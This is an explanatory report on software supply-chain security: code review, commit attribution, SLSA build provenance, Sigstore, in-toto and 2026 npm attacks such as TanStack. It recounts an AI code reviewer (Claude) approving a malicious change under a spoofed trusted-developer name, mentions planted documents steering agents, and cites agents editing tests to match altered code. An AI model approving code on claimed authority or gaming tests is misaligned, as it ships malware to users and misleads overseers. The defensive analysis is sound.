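These strengths and weaknesses suit a reviewer that can block a change but can't approve one, because a wrong objection only wastes some of a person's time, while a wrong approval may send malicious code to the shops. Koch's proposal similarly doesn't let a passing check cancel out a failed check of the same claim. Osmani does something comparable on his own projects, where agents sort incoming changes by risk and he decides what to merge. He spends a few minutes on the changes they consider safe and much longer on the rest. This saves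 time, but a malicious change that the agents sort as low-risk gets less of his attention.

### Names that anyone can type

Some reviewers, human or AI, consider who wrote a change as well as what it does. In April 2026, the security company Manifold Security showed the risk in this by putting a trusted developer's name on a malicious change and sending it to an automated review process that used Anthropic's Claude. SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity*, which draws on reporting by The Register, says the AI reviewer approved the change. The process had instructions to approve requests from "recognized industry legends".

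The demonstration doesn't show how often Claude approves malicious code when it has better instructions. A human following the same rule could make the same mistake, although Manifold argues that a person might question an unusual change. Checking the developer's signature would have exposed the false name, but the rule would still have been unsafe because an attacker can steal a well-known developer's account or use a planted document to steer that developer's agent.

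The attack worked because git accepts any author name, as the false commits on PHP's server had already shown. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich et al., 2025) explains that git separates three roles. The author makes the change, the committer adds it to the history, and the pusher sends it to the hosting platform. Only the pusher has to log in. GitHub still uses the email address in the author field to link the commit to a user's profile, which makes an unchecked claim of authorship look official.

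The researchers examined about 50,000 critical open-source projects and found that somebody could abuse the contribution process in 85.9% of them. They also found 573,043 email addresses in old commits that a stranger could claim on GitHub. The stranger's profile would then show years of somebody else's work, which could impress a reviewer who relies on reputation. Signing commits would help, but 95.4% of the users had never signed one.

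A "Co-authored-by" line naming an AI model is even weaker evidence, because it is ordinary text in the commit message. A person can add it to code that no model worked on, and an agent can leave it out. SLSA's source provenance is stronger evidence because it identifies the account that logged in and submitted the change. The payment company would still need to know whether the engineer or the agent was using that account.

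### Signed records of agents and approvals

Some projects have begun to record an agent's help separately from a human's responsibility for the code. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* describes the Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" line, which names the agent and the model version. The kernel's rules forbid agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code, because only a human can legally certify that. Fedora, a version of Linux, uses a similar line to "Assisted-by" and holds the human contributor fully accountable. These conventions make clear who is responsible for a change, but anyone can type the lines.

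A company can give each agent its own signing key and check that the key matches the agent named in the commit. This would expose a person who tries to pass off their own change as the agent's, but not an engineer who signs the agent's code with a personal key.

The TODO Group, a community for companies' open-source offices, describes an experimental open-source project called OpenFab that tries to record the whole process. OpenFab turns a request in ordinary language into a specification with criteria that a program can check, writes or changes the code, and runs the checks. If they pass, it signs an attestation of how it produced the result. A configurable number of people, such as two out of five, must also approve before the merge, and the system prevents contributors from merging their own work. The agent's instructions are kept in a versioned file, so reviewers can examine them too.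 The attestations stay with the repository, and anyone can verify them offline or after the project moves to another hosting platform.

For the retry change, such a record could list the agent and model, the checks that passed, and the two employees who approved the change. Nobody could confirm the record by repeating the request to the model, because the model might write different code. The record's reliability therefore depends on how well it is protected from the agent.

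OpenFab's checks can also miss errors because the system derives both the criteria and the code from the same request. If it misinterprets what the shops need, the code may pass checks that contain the same mistake. Osmani warns of a related problem, in which an agent changes how the code behaves and then changes the test to match. He advises reviewers to read test changes more carefully than code changes. The employees who approve the retry change should therefore read the criteria as well as the 40 lines.

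The TODO Group regards the format and scope of such records as open questions, including how to record the level of human review. Koch suggests a "gate receipt" for each decision that would list the exact revision, the rules in force, the evidence the system accepted or rejected, and how independent the reviewer was. Approvals would expire after a set time, and the system would check them again immediately before the merge. Koch has published reference code, but its tests check only whether the system follows its own rules in prepared scenarios, not whether it would reduce the number of bad changes a busy team approves.

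## Signed records of how software was built

The payment company can now show which revision its employees approved. But the shops install a container image, and they can't prove from its bytes alone which revision it came from. Build provenance is the build platform's signed record of what it produced and from which source, so it links the image to a revision.

### Inside one build record

SLSA recommends writing build provenance as an in-toto statement, a format that grew out of the in-toto framework for signing each step of a supply chain. A statement has a subject, which identifies one or more artifacts by digest, and a predicate, which makes a claim about them. The claim could concern a test run or a security scan. For builds, SLSA defines a predicate with fixed fields. A shortened statement for version 1.8 of the payment service might look like this, with plain names in place of the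 long identifiers that real statements use:

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "payment-service",
      "digest": { "sha256": "c41d…7be2" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA Provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "container-image-workflow v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "payment-service",
        "ref": "refs/heads/main",
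        "workflow": "release.yml"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "payment-service",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "3f7c…a91e" } },
        { "name": "retry-library 2.4",
          "digest": { "sha256": "90ab…16d4" } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "hosted-build-platform" },
      "metadata": { "startedOn": "2026-11-03T14:09:00Z" }
    }
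  }
}
```

The build started four minutes after main moved to revision 3f7c…a91e. According to the statement, the platform ran the release workflow, a file of build instructions, from main. It fetched that revision and version 2.4 of the retry library, and produced an image whose digest begins with c41d. A shop can compute the digest of the image it downloaded and compare it with the statement's subject, then compare the revision with the one in the approval. The statement also records the library version, which the reviewer could not have known because the agent's dependency entry allowed any 2.x release from 2.3 onward.

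### Who supplies each value

One signature covers the whole statement, but VirtusLab points out that the build tool, the storage for finished files and the platform's control plane each hold only part of the evidence for it. The control plane starts builds and writes the records. SLSA treats it as trusted and whoever defines the build steps as untrusted.

| Part of the record | Who supplies it | What the platform has to verify |
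|---|---|---|
| Image digest | Possibly the build's own steps | Nothing, even at the highest build level |
| Builder | The platform | Nothing further, since the platform is naming itself |
| Repository, branch and workflow | Whoever starts the build | That the record shows what it received, but not that the values are acceptable |
| Source revision | Usually the platform, when it looks up the branch | Nothing at Level 2, where the build steps may fill it in |
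| Other dependencies | The platform or the build steps | As for the source revision, and the list may be incomplete |

SLSA allows the build steps to supply the image digest because a build can copy any file from its inputs to its outputs, so it could "produce" any artifact anyway. An attacker could run a build that lists the payment service's digest as its output, but the record would name the attacker's repository, and a verifier set to accept only builds from the company's repository would reject it.

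The builder field is only as trustworthy as the signature on it, so SLSA requires verifiers to accept only specific pairs of signer and builder. For example, GitHub may sign for builds on GitHub Actions, its build service, but not for builds on Google's. If a platform has a more and a less secure way of running builds, each needs its own identifier. Otherwise a build run the less secure way could pass for a more secure one.

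SLSA classes the repository, branch and workflow as external parameters, which it treats as untrusted. If the agent starts the release from its own branch, the platform runs the build and signs an accurate record naming that branch, and the mistake stays hidden until a verifier checks whether the recorded branch is main. Parameters can also change what a build does, for example by switching off the tests, so SLSA advises verifiers to reject any they don't recognise. It also recommends moving settings from parameters into the repository, so that the revision's digest covers them.

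The source revision matters most for deciding whether the shops get approved code, but SLSA doesn't require it as a separate field at any build level. The required parameters may contain only a branch name, such as main, and the exact revision goes in the optional list of resolved dependencies. At Level 2, the build steps may fill in that list. SLSA is unclear about whether they still may at Level 3, but it does call for platforms to document which values they haven't verified. The payment company should read that documentation before relying on the revision in its records.

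The rest of the dependency list is "best effort" at every level. If a build script downloads a second script, which then downloads an archive, the list should include both downloads, but it may not, so a verifier can't conclude from a short list that the build used nothing else.

### What each build level adds

SLSA's Build Track grades how hard such a record would be to falsify. Level 1 requires only that the platform generate provenance automatically and that the company pass it on to its users. The record may be incomplete and unsigned, but it can still show that someone built version 1.8 from a revision that never reached the official repository.

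At Level 2, the build must run on a hosted platform, not on someone's own computer, and the platform must sign the record. If anyone alters the image after the build, its digest no longer matches the signed one. The platform also needs some protection against tampering by the people who define the build steps, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for it and states that an attack may be easy. The level is meant to deter people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could be fired. A coding agent faces neither risk, so Level 2 probably offers less protection when an agent can edit the build steps than when only employees can.

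To block forgery rather than only deter it, Level 3 requires the build platform to prevent builds from influencing one another and to keep its signing secrets out of reach of the build steps. Forging a record should then require exploiting a vulnerability, which SLSA considers beyond most adversaries. SLSA intends this level for most software releases, though reaching it usually requires significant changes to an existing platform.

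None of the levels covers the history of an artifact's dependencies. The payment service could reach Level 3 with a retry library that has no provenance. SLSA rates each artifact separately because otherwise a project couldn't reach a level until all its dependencies had. An early draft had a fourth level that required fixed versions of all dependencies, no undeclared inputs, a complete dependency list and reproducible builds. Those requirements would help most with the input match, but SLSA now lists them only as possibilities for a future version.

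### Signing with a key that lasts minutes

A platform could sign all its records with one key for years. But a thief who copied the key could sign false records until somebody noticed, and every verifier would then have to learn to reject it. Sigstore's *Overview* describes how the open-source project Sigstore avoids this by using each key only once. For the payment service, the process would run as follows:

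1. The build platform issues an identity token to the running workflow. The token is a short signed message that names the repository, the workflow and the branch.
2. Signing software creates a new pair of keys in memory and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, and also goes into a public log of certificates.
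4. The software signs the build statement with the private key and discards the key.
5. The statement's digest, the signature and the certificate go into Rekor, a public log that accepts additions but no changes. Rekor adds a signed time.

A shop may check the signature a year later, after the certificate has expired. Rekor's time stamp lets it confirm that the signing took place during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. The shop's software also checks that the signature matches the public key, that Sigstore issued the certificate and that the log contains the entry. It must also compare the identity in the certificate with the workflow it expected. Attackers can get valid certificates for workflows in their own repositories, so a valid signature alone doesn't show that the expected workflow was used.

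Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It computes a digest of every entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until a single digest covers the whole log. Changing an old entry would change that top digest, which Rekor has already signed. Each extra layer doubles the number of entries covered, so Rekor can prove that a log of a million entries contains a given entry by supplying about 20 digests. The operator might still try to show different logs to different people. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* announced stronger protection through witnessing, in which outside parties confirm that each new state of the log extends the previous one.

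These logs reveal misuse only if someone checks them. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that Fulcio might issue a certificate to an attacker who has taken over an account or the service that issues identity tokens. Fulcio doesn't monitor the log for such cases and leaves that to the identities' owners. The payment company could set up an alert for every new signature in its release workflow's name, which would also reveal any unplanned release the agent started.

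Builds still need to be isolated when signing keys are short-lived, because any build step that can obtain the identity token can use it to get a certificate and sign its own statement.

### Publishing without a stored password

The same identity tokens can replace the long-lived registry tokens that projects use to upload releases. Traditionally, a project stored its registry token in its build platform's settings, and anyone who copied it could upload from anywhere. With trusted publishing, the payment company would tell the registry once which repository and workflow may publish its package. On each release, the workflow presents a fresh identity token, and the registry accepts the upload if the token names that repository and workflow. The company then doesn't need to store a long-lived upload token where an agent's session could find it.

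PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, introduced trusted publishing in 2023. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, a security company that helped design the feature, reported that over 19,000 projects had registered for it after 18 months. PyPI (2025) reported more than 50,000 projects and said that over 20% of the year's file uploads had used trusted publishing.

Trusted publishing controls who can upload, but by itself it doesn't give the shop the signed evidence that attestations provide. According to Sigstore, PyPI projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub upload tool produce attestations by default. Each attestation ties the file to a repository, a workflow and even a particular commit. The signer is expected to be the project's trusted publisher, according to PyPI's *attestation internals*. PyPI (2024) also checks attestations on upload and rejects any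 it cannot verify. It adopted this rule after finding that neither it nor users could verify many of the older signatures that projects had uploaded.

Trusted publishing doesn't help much if an older upload route stays open. In March 2026 an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, and published two malicious versions. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that earlier axios releases had come through a trusted publisher, but the account still allowed direct uploads. crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, lets projects switch off uploads with stored tokens, which closes one such route.

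### Accurate records of the wrong build

Even unforgeable provenance has a basic limit. The platform reports what it observed, and it doesn't know what the company meant to release.

Santos-Grueiro divides four malicious releases from the 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python library, into two pairs. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 came through the project's own workflow, so checking the publisher's identity would have found nothing wrong. The attacker uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 with an old token that nobody had revoked, and those lacked the attestations that users could have expected. Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, writes that trusted publishing and attestations let responders audit the malicious activity during and after the incident. The records could not have blocked the two releases from the official workflow, but they helped people understand how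 the attack happened.

This has happened repeatedly. In advisories about malicious npm packages from April 2023 to September 2026, Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

A record can also mislead when nobody is attacking. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found packages whose provenance named a different revision from the one actually built. Some release workflows start from the approved revision, change the version number, commit the result and build from that new commit, but the record names the commit that triggered the workflow. In one Rust package, the embedded file and the registry's trusted publishing record pointed to different commits.

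Solarin and colleagues examined 134 packages that their rebuilds had failed to match byte for byte, and found 185 causes. Eleven were mismatched revisions, and 38 were changes that the workflow made to the source files before building. The study covered only packages with mismatches, so the counts don't show how common the problem is overall. Still, the payment company could have a valid approval of revision 3f7c…a91e and a valid build record naming the same revision, while the image contains files that no reviewer saw. It could avoid this by changing the version number in the pull request, before review, and not allowing the workflow to edit source files.

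### Declaring the steps in advance

The original in-toto design narrows the gap between what happened and what the project intended by requiring the project to write down its intentions. The project's owner signs this document, which Torres-Arias and colleagues call a layout. It specifies which steps must take place, whose keys may sign for each step, and how the files that leave one step must match those that enter the next. It also has an expiry date, so an attacker can't keep presenting an outdated layout.

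Whoever carries out a step, whether a person or a machine, signs a "link". This is a record of the digests of the files that went in and the files that came out. Suppose the payment company's layout has three steps. A release engineer tags the source, the build platform compiles it into a program, and a separate machine packages the program as an image. After the build, somebody with access to the storage between the two machines replaces the program. The links would then look like this:

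| Step | Key that signed | Files in | Files out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Release engineer | none | source 5d20…44c8 |
| Build | Build platform | source 5d20…44c8 | program 81fe…0b37 |
| Package | Packaging machine | program e09c…d512 | image c41d…7be2 |

All three signatures are valid, and the shop's image matches the digest that the packaging machine recorded, so a check of the last step alone would pass. But the layout requires the program entering the package step to match the one that left the build step. The verifier compares 81fe…0b37 with e09c…d512 and rejects the release. The intruder can't repair the records without the build platform's key. Leaving out the build link doesn't help either, because the layout requires one.

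But if the intruder also holds the packaging machine's key, they can sign a link that lists program 81fe…0b37 as the input while packaging something else, and every rule passes. The layout can require several parties to perform a step and report the same result, so that one stolen key isn't enough. A thief with the key for a testing step could forge test results but couldn't change the program. The owner's key is the most dangerous one to lose, because whoever holds it can write a new layout that accepts any software.

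Torres-Arias and colleagues, who designed in-toto, compared three deployments of it with 30 past compromises and concluded that the deployments could have addressed between 83% and 100% of them. Their analysis assumes that developers' computers are secure, which is a large assumption when a coding agent runs on one of them and reads text from strangers. The owner of a layout also decides which steps it requires. CNCF's *in-toto security self-assessment* says the framework isn't meant to recommend how projects should perform their steps. If the payment company's layout has no step for testing, a release without tests will pass verification.

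### How many packages carry provenance

Published adoption rates differ widely, mostly because they count different packages. Solarin and colleagues checked the latest version of packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. Only 2.0–6.6% carried attestations or similar publishing records, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, a test that just 13.7% of randomly chosen candidates passed in one of the samples. Among these active packages, adoption was much higher:

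| Registry | What Santos-Grueiro counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Packages with signed provenance on any release | 43% |
| PyPI | Packages with an attestation on any release | 40% |
| crates.io | Packages with a trusted publishing record, but no attestation | 13% |
| RubyGems | Releases with a Sigstore-style signature | 5.9% |
| Maven Central (Java) | Releases with a Sigstore-style signature | 0.1% |

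Some of the samples favour projects that publish often and automatically, so the table probably slightly overstates provenance rates even for active packages. On npm, 51.4% of popular packages carry provenance, compared with 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. People mostly install popular packages, so the rate they encounter is closer to the higher figure.

But a single program needs many packages. If the payment service had ten dependencies, each with an independent 51.4% chance of carrying provenance, the chance that all ten carried it would be about 1 in 780. Real packages aren't independent, because one team often maintains several, but complete coverage would still be rare. Coverage can also lapse. Of 188 packages whose stable releases had ever carried provenance or an attestation, 19 later published a stable release without it.

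Much less is known about how many consumers check any of this. *Are we attested yet?*, a tracker of npm's top 500 packages, explains that npm users can run a command to verify the attestations of their installed packages. But they have to remember to run it. pnpm, another tool for installing npm packages, has an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories, belonging to 2,645 owners, with this setting switched on. That count leaves out private repositories and other tools, so it gives little indication of how many consumers check overall. The setting also checks only what kind of evidence a release has, not whether the provenance names the right repository.

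### Why projects find it hard

*Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (2024) drew on GitHub issues, where developers publicly report problems. One group of 176 issues concerned generating provenance, which developers found complicated, especially at the higher SLSA levels. SLSA's own generator for GitHub lacked flexibility for projects whose builds differed from the kind it was designed for. Developers who used the generator and its companion verifier encountered incompatible versions, runtime errors, missing messages and failures that blocked their whole workflow.

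People file issues when something goes wrong, so the study can't show how many projects adopted SLSA without trouble. Some of the tools have also improved since 2024. But a failure that blocks the workflow is a serious deterrent for a small project, because it stops a release over a security record that users may never check.

Adoption at the registries is some evidence that convenience matters more than time. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* dates the adoption of Sigstore-signed attestations to November 2024 on PyPI and January 2025 on Maven Central. PyPI started only two months earlier, yet the gap in adoption is enormous, even allowing for one figure counting packages and the other releases. On PyPI, projects that already use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool get attestations without any extra work. Maven Central already required an older kind of signature, made with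 the project's own key, on every file. Its projects may have seen little reason to add another, although the older signature doesn't show how the file was built or from what source.

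## Keeping a build isolated so that its record can be trusted

A shop can check the build platform's signature on the payment service's provenance. That signature is good evidence only if the build was isolated, meaning nothing outside its declared inputs could alter it or reach the platform's signing secrets. In May 2026 an attacker broke that isolation in the builds of TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for websites, and published malware whose provenance passed every cryptographic check.

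### The TanStack compromise

On 11 May, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm. TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) traces the attack to a chain of three weaknesses in the project's build automation. The attacker didn't steal a stored npm token or change anything on the main branch.

The attack began with a TanStack workflow that measured how each proposed change would affect the size of the libraries. The workflow automatically built code from outsiders' pull requests in a context meant for the project's own trusted code, so it ran the malicious code when the attacker opened a pull request. TanStack's ordinary test workflow, by contrast, waited for a maintainer's approval, which never came. The malicious commit used the invented author name "claude" but had no connection to Anthropic's model.

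The code then contaminated a cache, a store of downloaded packages that later builds reuse. GitHub let the size check and the release build share this cache. Minutes later the attacker emptied the pull request, closed it and deleted its branch, so reviewers had nothing suspicious to look at, but the contaminated cache entry remained.

Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started a release build. The build restored the contaminated cache and ran the attacker's code, which took the workflow's identity token and used it to upload packages directly to npm. A second merge, about a minute after the first, started another release build, with the same result.

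Both merged changes were ordinary fixes, and both builds started from the right branch, so an auditor who compared the approvals with main would have found nothing wrong. The input match failed because the builds used files that an outsider had planted. The publication match also failed, because the malicious code did the upload and the workflow's publishing step never ran.

The malware stole credentials from computers that installed the packages, then found other packages that the victims maintained and republished them with the malware added. SLSA counts more than 170 affected packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) confirms that the attack reached the monitoring company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

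### Three isolation rules

According to SLSA, the attack violated three of the rules that a platform must enforce at Build Level 3.

| Level 3 rule | What happened at TanStack |
|---|---|
| One build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache that another build uses | The size check filled a cache that the release build restored |
| A build must not be able to access the platform's secrets, such as its signing key | Code in the release build took the identity token from the platform's memory |
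| One build must not be able to persist into a later build or influence its environment | The attacker's code outlived the size check and ran again in the release build |

Two of these violations happened through the cache, but the rules cover different dangers. A platform could separate its caches and still reuse a machine where an earlier build had left a program running.

Anyone who obtains the identity token can use it to get a certificate from Sigstore, so until the token expires, leaking it is about as bad as leaking a signing key.

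The platform has to protect the build's contents as well as the signature. Even with the token out of reach, a signer outside the build would have issued a valid signed record for any packages the attacker's code had quietly altered.

TanStack's developers had labelled the size check as untrusted and given it read-only permissions, but GitHub saves caches with an internal credential that those permissions don't restrict. Linsley notes that a security researcher had documented this type of attack in 2024. If careful developers can miss such a detail, it makes sense that SLSA makes the platform responsible for isolation, rather than each project.

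### Why the packages did not meet Level 3

The packages' attestations were valid, but SLSA places npm's built-in provenance at Build Level 2, which doesn't require the isolation that failed here. The Hacker News (2026) quoted a researcher at the security company StepSecurity, who said that the packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations", and several other reports also gave the level as 3.

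The confusion is understandable because both levels use the same provenance format, which has no field for the level. The level describes the platform, so a verifier has to decide in advance how far to trust each builder.

The SLSA project has an interest in this correction, since the incident would reflect much worse on its specification if Level 3 packages had carried the malware. The specification does support the correction, though, because Level 3 explicitly forbids cache poisoning. That rule also makes SLSA's claim that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the attack true almost by definition. Buyers still need to find out whether a particular platform follows the rules, and they can't learn that from the provenance.

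SLSA also distinguishes the two levels by whom the user has to trust. At Level 3 that is the platform, while at Level 2 it also includes every developer who can influence the build and, by the same logic, any coding agent that can.

### The check that would have passed and the warning nobody used

The TanStack records correctly listed GitHub's hosted build machines, TanStack's repository and its release workflow on main. The attacker had taken over a build in the legitimate pipeline, so a check for the expected builder would have passed.

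The runs' status was a better clue. The malicious code broke the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step and both runs ended as "failed", yet new versions appeared on npm. A program can easily detect that contradiction, but SLSA notes that standard tools for checking provenance don't look at a run's status.

The status came too late to block the uploads. npm received the first batch eight seconds before its run ended and the second six seconds before its run ended, when neither run had failed yet. A registry could act on the status only if it held each new version until the run finished. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) announced plans for a holding period on npm, which GitHub owns. Under "staged publishing", a package's owners would have time to review a release and would have to approve it with a second login factor before it went live. The delay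 would also leave time to check the run's status.

An alert alone would have helped less. SLSA's estimate that one could have shortened the exposure by hours seems optimistic, because an outside researcher reported the malware about 20 minutes after the uploads. Removal took longer because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's security team to remove nearly all the affected packages.

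Linsley also considers it lucky that the attacker broke the tests. A more careful attacker would have left them working, and the malicious versions might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Alerts for failed runs are worth having, but a successful run is not evidence that the build was clean.

### Later malicious releases with valid provenance

On 28 August 2026, an attacker published ten malicious versions of openapi-react-query-codegen, a tool that generates code for web applications. Mend's *Mini Shai-Hulud hits openapi-react-query-codegen* says the tool gets roughly 150,000 downloads a week. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* explains that anyone with a GitHub account could start the project's release workflow by commenting on a pull request. The workflow, which had permission to publish, then built the code in that pull request. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised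 in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten versions had valid provenance.

This was mainly a configuration error. The build could reach the publishing identity, as at TanStack, which Level 3 forbids. But the attacker didn't need one build to interfere with another, because the release workflow fetched a stranger's code and built it. Even a perfectly isolated platform would have done the same. A verifier could catch this by comparing the revision that was built with the approved one, but only if the record includes the built revision and not just the workflow's branch.

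*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. On 9 September, an attacker used the account of the maintainer of the npm package dforge-mcp for 105 minutes. The attacker changed the release workflow so that any push to main would start it, and 14 minutes later rewrote it to publish without supervision. One malicious version failed to install, but the next remained the latest version for just over 35 minutes.

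Isolation did not fail in this case. CloudSEK found no exploited flaw in GitHub or npm and called each step "an authorised action taken with a stolen key". The provenance was accurate and recorded the intruder's commit. A verifier who checked only the repository and workflow would have accepted the release, but one who also looked for an approval of that commit would presumably have found none. CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever somebody changes what starts a release workflow. In this case, the alert would have come 14 minutes before the workflow could publish.

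A June attack on at least 32 Red Hat packages also relied on stolen access. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the attacker used an employee's GitHub account to push malicious commits without code review. Red Hat's pipeline then published the packages with valid provenance.

The July attack on AsyncAPI, a project for describing software interfaces, combined both kinds of failure. According to GitGuardian, another security company, the attacker opened 37 pull requests, nearly all of them noise about a fake charity page. One stole a bot's access token by exploiting a workflow that ran outsiders' code. The attacker used the token to push malicious commits, which the project's release workflows published. A contributor had reported the vulnerable workflow 58 days earlier, but nobody had merged the proposed fix.

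Of these five attacks, only the one on TanStack relied on one build contaminating another. Five publicised cases don't show how common each type is, but they suggest that a company with a perfectly isolated build platform could still ship malware if a single account can change the main branch or the release workflow.

### Separate caches

The simplest remedy is to give release builds their own cache, or none. SLSA recommends that a cache entry's name depend on all its inputs, including indirect ones. TanStack's entry was named after the digest of the lock file, which covered the list of packages but not the files that the attacker had put into the cache. The release build therefore found an entry with the right name, even though it contained the attacker's files.

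Building a release without a cache takes longer. TanStack's cache entry, for example, held 1.1 gigabytes that the build would have to download again. The delay hardly matters to a company with one release a week, but it adds up for a project that releases many times a day. Test builds can still share a cache as long as release builds never read from it.

Separating the test and release caches is especially useful with a coding agent. The payment company's agent may open dozens of pull requests a day, and each could start a test build that runs code nobody has approved. If test builds can write to the release cache, unapproved code can affect a release even if reviewers make no mistakes. The company still has to trust the platform operator to keep the caches separate.

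### Signing outside the build

Keeping the signing identity out of reach of the project's build steps takes more work. The platform can run those steps in one environment and sign in another, where none of the project's code runs. The signer computes the finished image's digest, adds what the platform observed about the build, and signs the result. A malicious build step could still damage the image, but it could not write its own record or sign a different file.

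According to SLSA, projects on GitHub currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow that somebody else maintains. Trust then moves from each project's developers to whoever controls the workflow. This leaves fewer people to trust, but a compromise of the workflow could affect every project that uses it. SLSA advises projects to refer to such components by digest, so that nobody can silently replace them as the attacker did with the tj-actions tags.

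A shared workflow also limits how a project can build its software. Developers had already complained about this limit in SLSA's own provenance generator. A company with an unusual build may have to simplify it or stay at Level 2.

Publishing rights need similar protection. Linsley points out that with trusted publishing, any code in the release workflow can obtain a token to publish, and nobody reviews individual releases. TanStack considered going back to short-lived tokens with a manual review, or checking which step of the workflow a release came from. A manual review would have stopped the May uploads if the reviewer had noticed that no release was due. But it adds another approval that busy people could give without checking, and it does little if the agent can use the reviewer's login.

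### Builds without network access

A build can also fetch everything it needs first, check each file against a known digest and then continue without a network connection. If a script tries to download an unlisted file, the build fails. The attacker's code at TanStack needed the network to upload packages to npm, so cutting the connection before any project code ran would have stopped those uploads.

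The restriction would not have stopped the same code from altering the package on disk and letting the normal publishing step upload it. It also doesn't make a listed dependency safe. If the retry library's own developers publish a malicious version and the payment company lists its digest, the build will accept it.

The main drawback of isolating a build is the preparation. Developers have to find every download hidden in their build scripts and list it with a digest, and they have to move tests that contact outside services out of the build. They also rely on the platform to enforce the isolation, and on whoever compiled the list to have chosen the right files.

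### Builds in hardware-protected environments

Even with all these remedies, the platform operator, or an intruder with the same access, could still falsify a build by changing the program while the platform compiles it, as the SolarWinds attackers did. Trusted execution environments address this problem. In the newer versions, the processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) so that the owner of the physical machine can't read it or change it unnoticed.

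*Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that a chip manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

The signature also has to show which software was running. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, a paper on a build system of that name, describe how the processor computes a digest of each component as it loads, from the firmware up to the build program. It combines these into a running measurement:

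`new measurement = digest(old measurement, followed by the component's digest)`

The final measurement therefore depends on all the components and their order. The chip signs a report containing the measurement and a short field that the software fills in. Kettle puts the digest of the build's provenance in that field, so the chip's signature covers the provenance too.

Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, designed a build process around such hardware. For the payment service, it would work like this:

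1. The platform starts a fresh protected virtual machine from a public image, whose expected measurement anyone can look up.
2. A small observer program in that machine opens a sandbox, a closed-off area for untrusted code.
3. The sandbox downloads the approved revision and reports its digest to the observer, which accepts only one such report.
4. The project's build instructions run in the sandbox, which then reports the digest of the finished image.
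5. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement and both digests.
6. The platform publishes the statement in a public log and destroys the virtual machine.

The sandbox is essential because the hardware measures the software only when the machine starts. If a build step later took over the observer, the measurement would still look correct. Encrypted memory is good at stopping attacks like SolarWinds, where the intruders controlled the build machine from outside the build. At TanStack the malicious code was inside the build, so encrypted memory would have protected it too. The sandbox would have kept that code from changing the recorded source digest. But the design does not forbid network access, so a workflow that fetched a contaminated cache could still have produced a bad package.

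Kettle does not yet have this inner barrier, but Arko and Asad plan to add a sandbox and a network block in the operating system's kernel. They argue that Kettle meets the Level 3 rule on signing keys because the key never leaves the processor. Keeping the key there prevents its theft, but code that took control inside the virtual machine might still get the chip to sign a false record.

### What hardware protection costs

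Hugenroth and colleagues measured a start-up delay of 42 seconds and builds that took about 14% longer in the default configuration and up to 68% longer with hardened sandboxes. A ten-minute build of the payment service would take about 12 minutes by default and up to 17 and a half with the stronger sandbox. The prototype built the Linux kernel and Clang, a large compiler, without changes to Clang's source code or build scripts. For most companies, a few extra minutes per release is a minor delay.

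Checking the result is cheap. In Kettle's case, a shop's software verifies one hardware signature and compares a few digests, without building anything.

This approach still requires trust, but in the chip maker instead of the platform operator. If the chip's secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, an attacker can forge reports. Arko and Asad expect researchers to keep finding flaws in the firmware. They exclude attackers who physically tamper with the processor or its memory, although the company that hosts the machines is best placed to do that.

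Even with an isolated build, a company may still have to trust its cloud provider. Hugenroth and colleagues ran their prototype on Amazon's Nitro system. *SoK* (2025), a survey of protected virtual machines in public clouds, points out that with Nitro, Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider. A company worried about Amazon's own staff would gain little from that version. The design also works with AMD and Intel hardware, although its overhead there may differ from the figures measured on Nitro. The survey also found that in Amazon's AMD service, a closed-source Amazon tool modified each customer's image before launch, and customers could not retrieve the modified image to work out its expected measurement.

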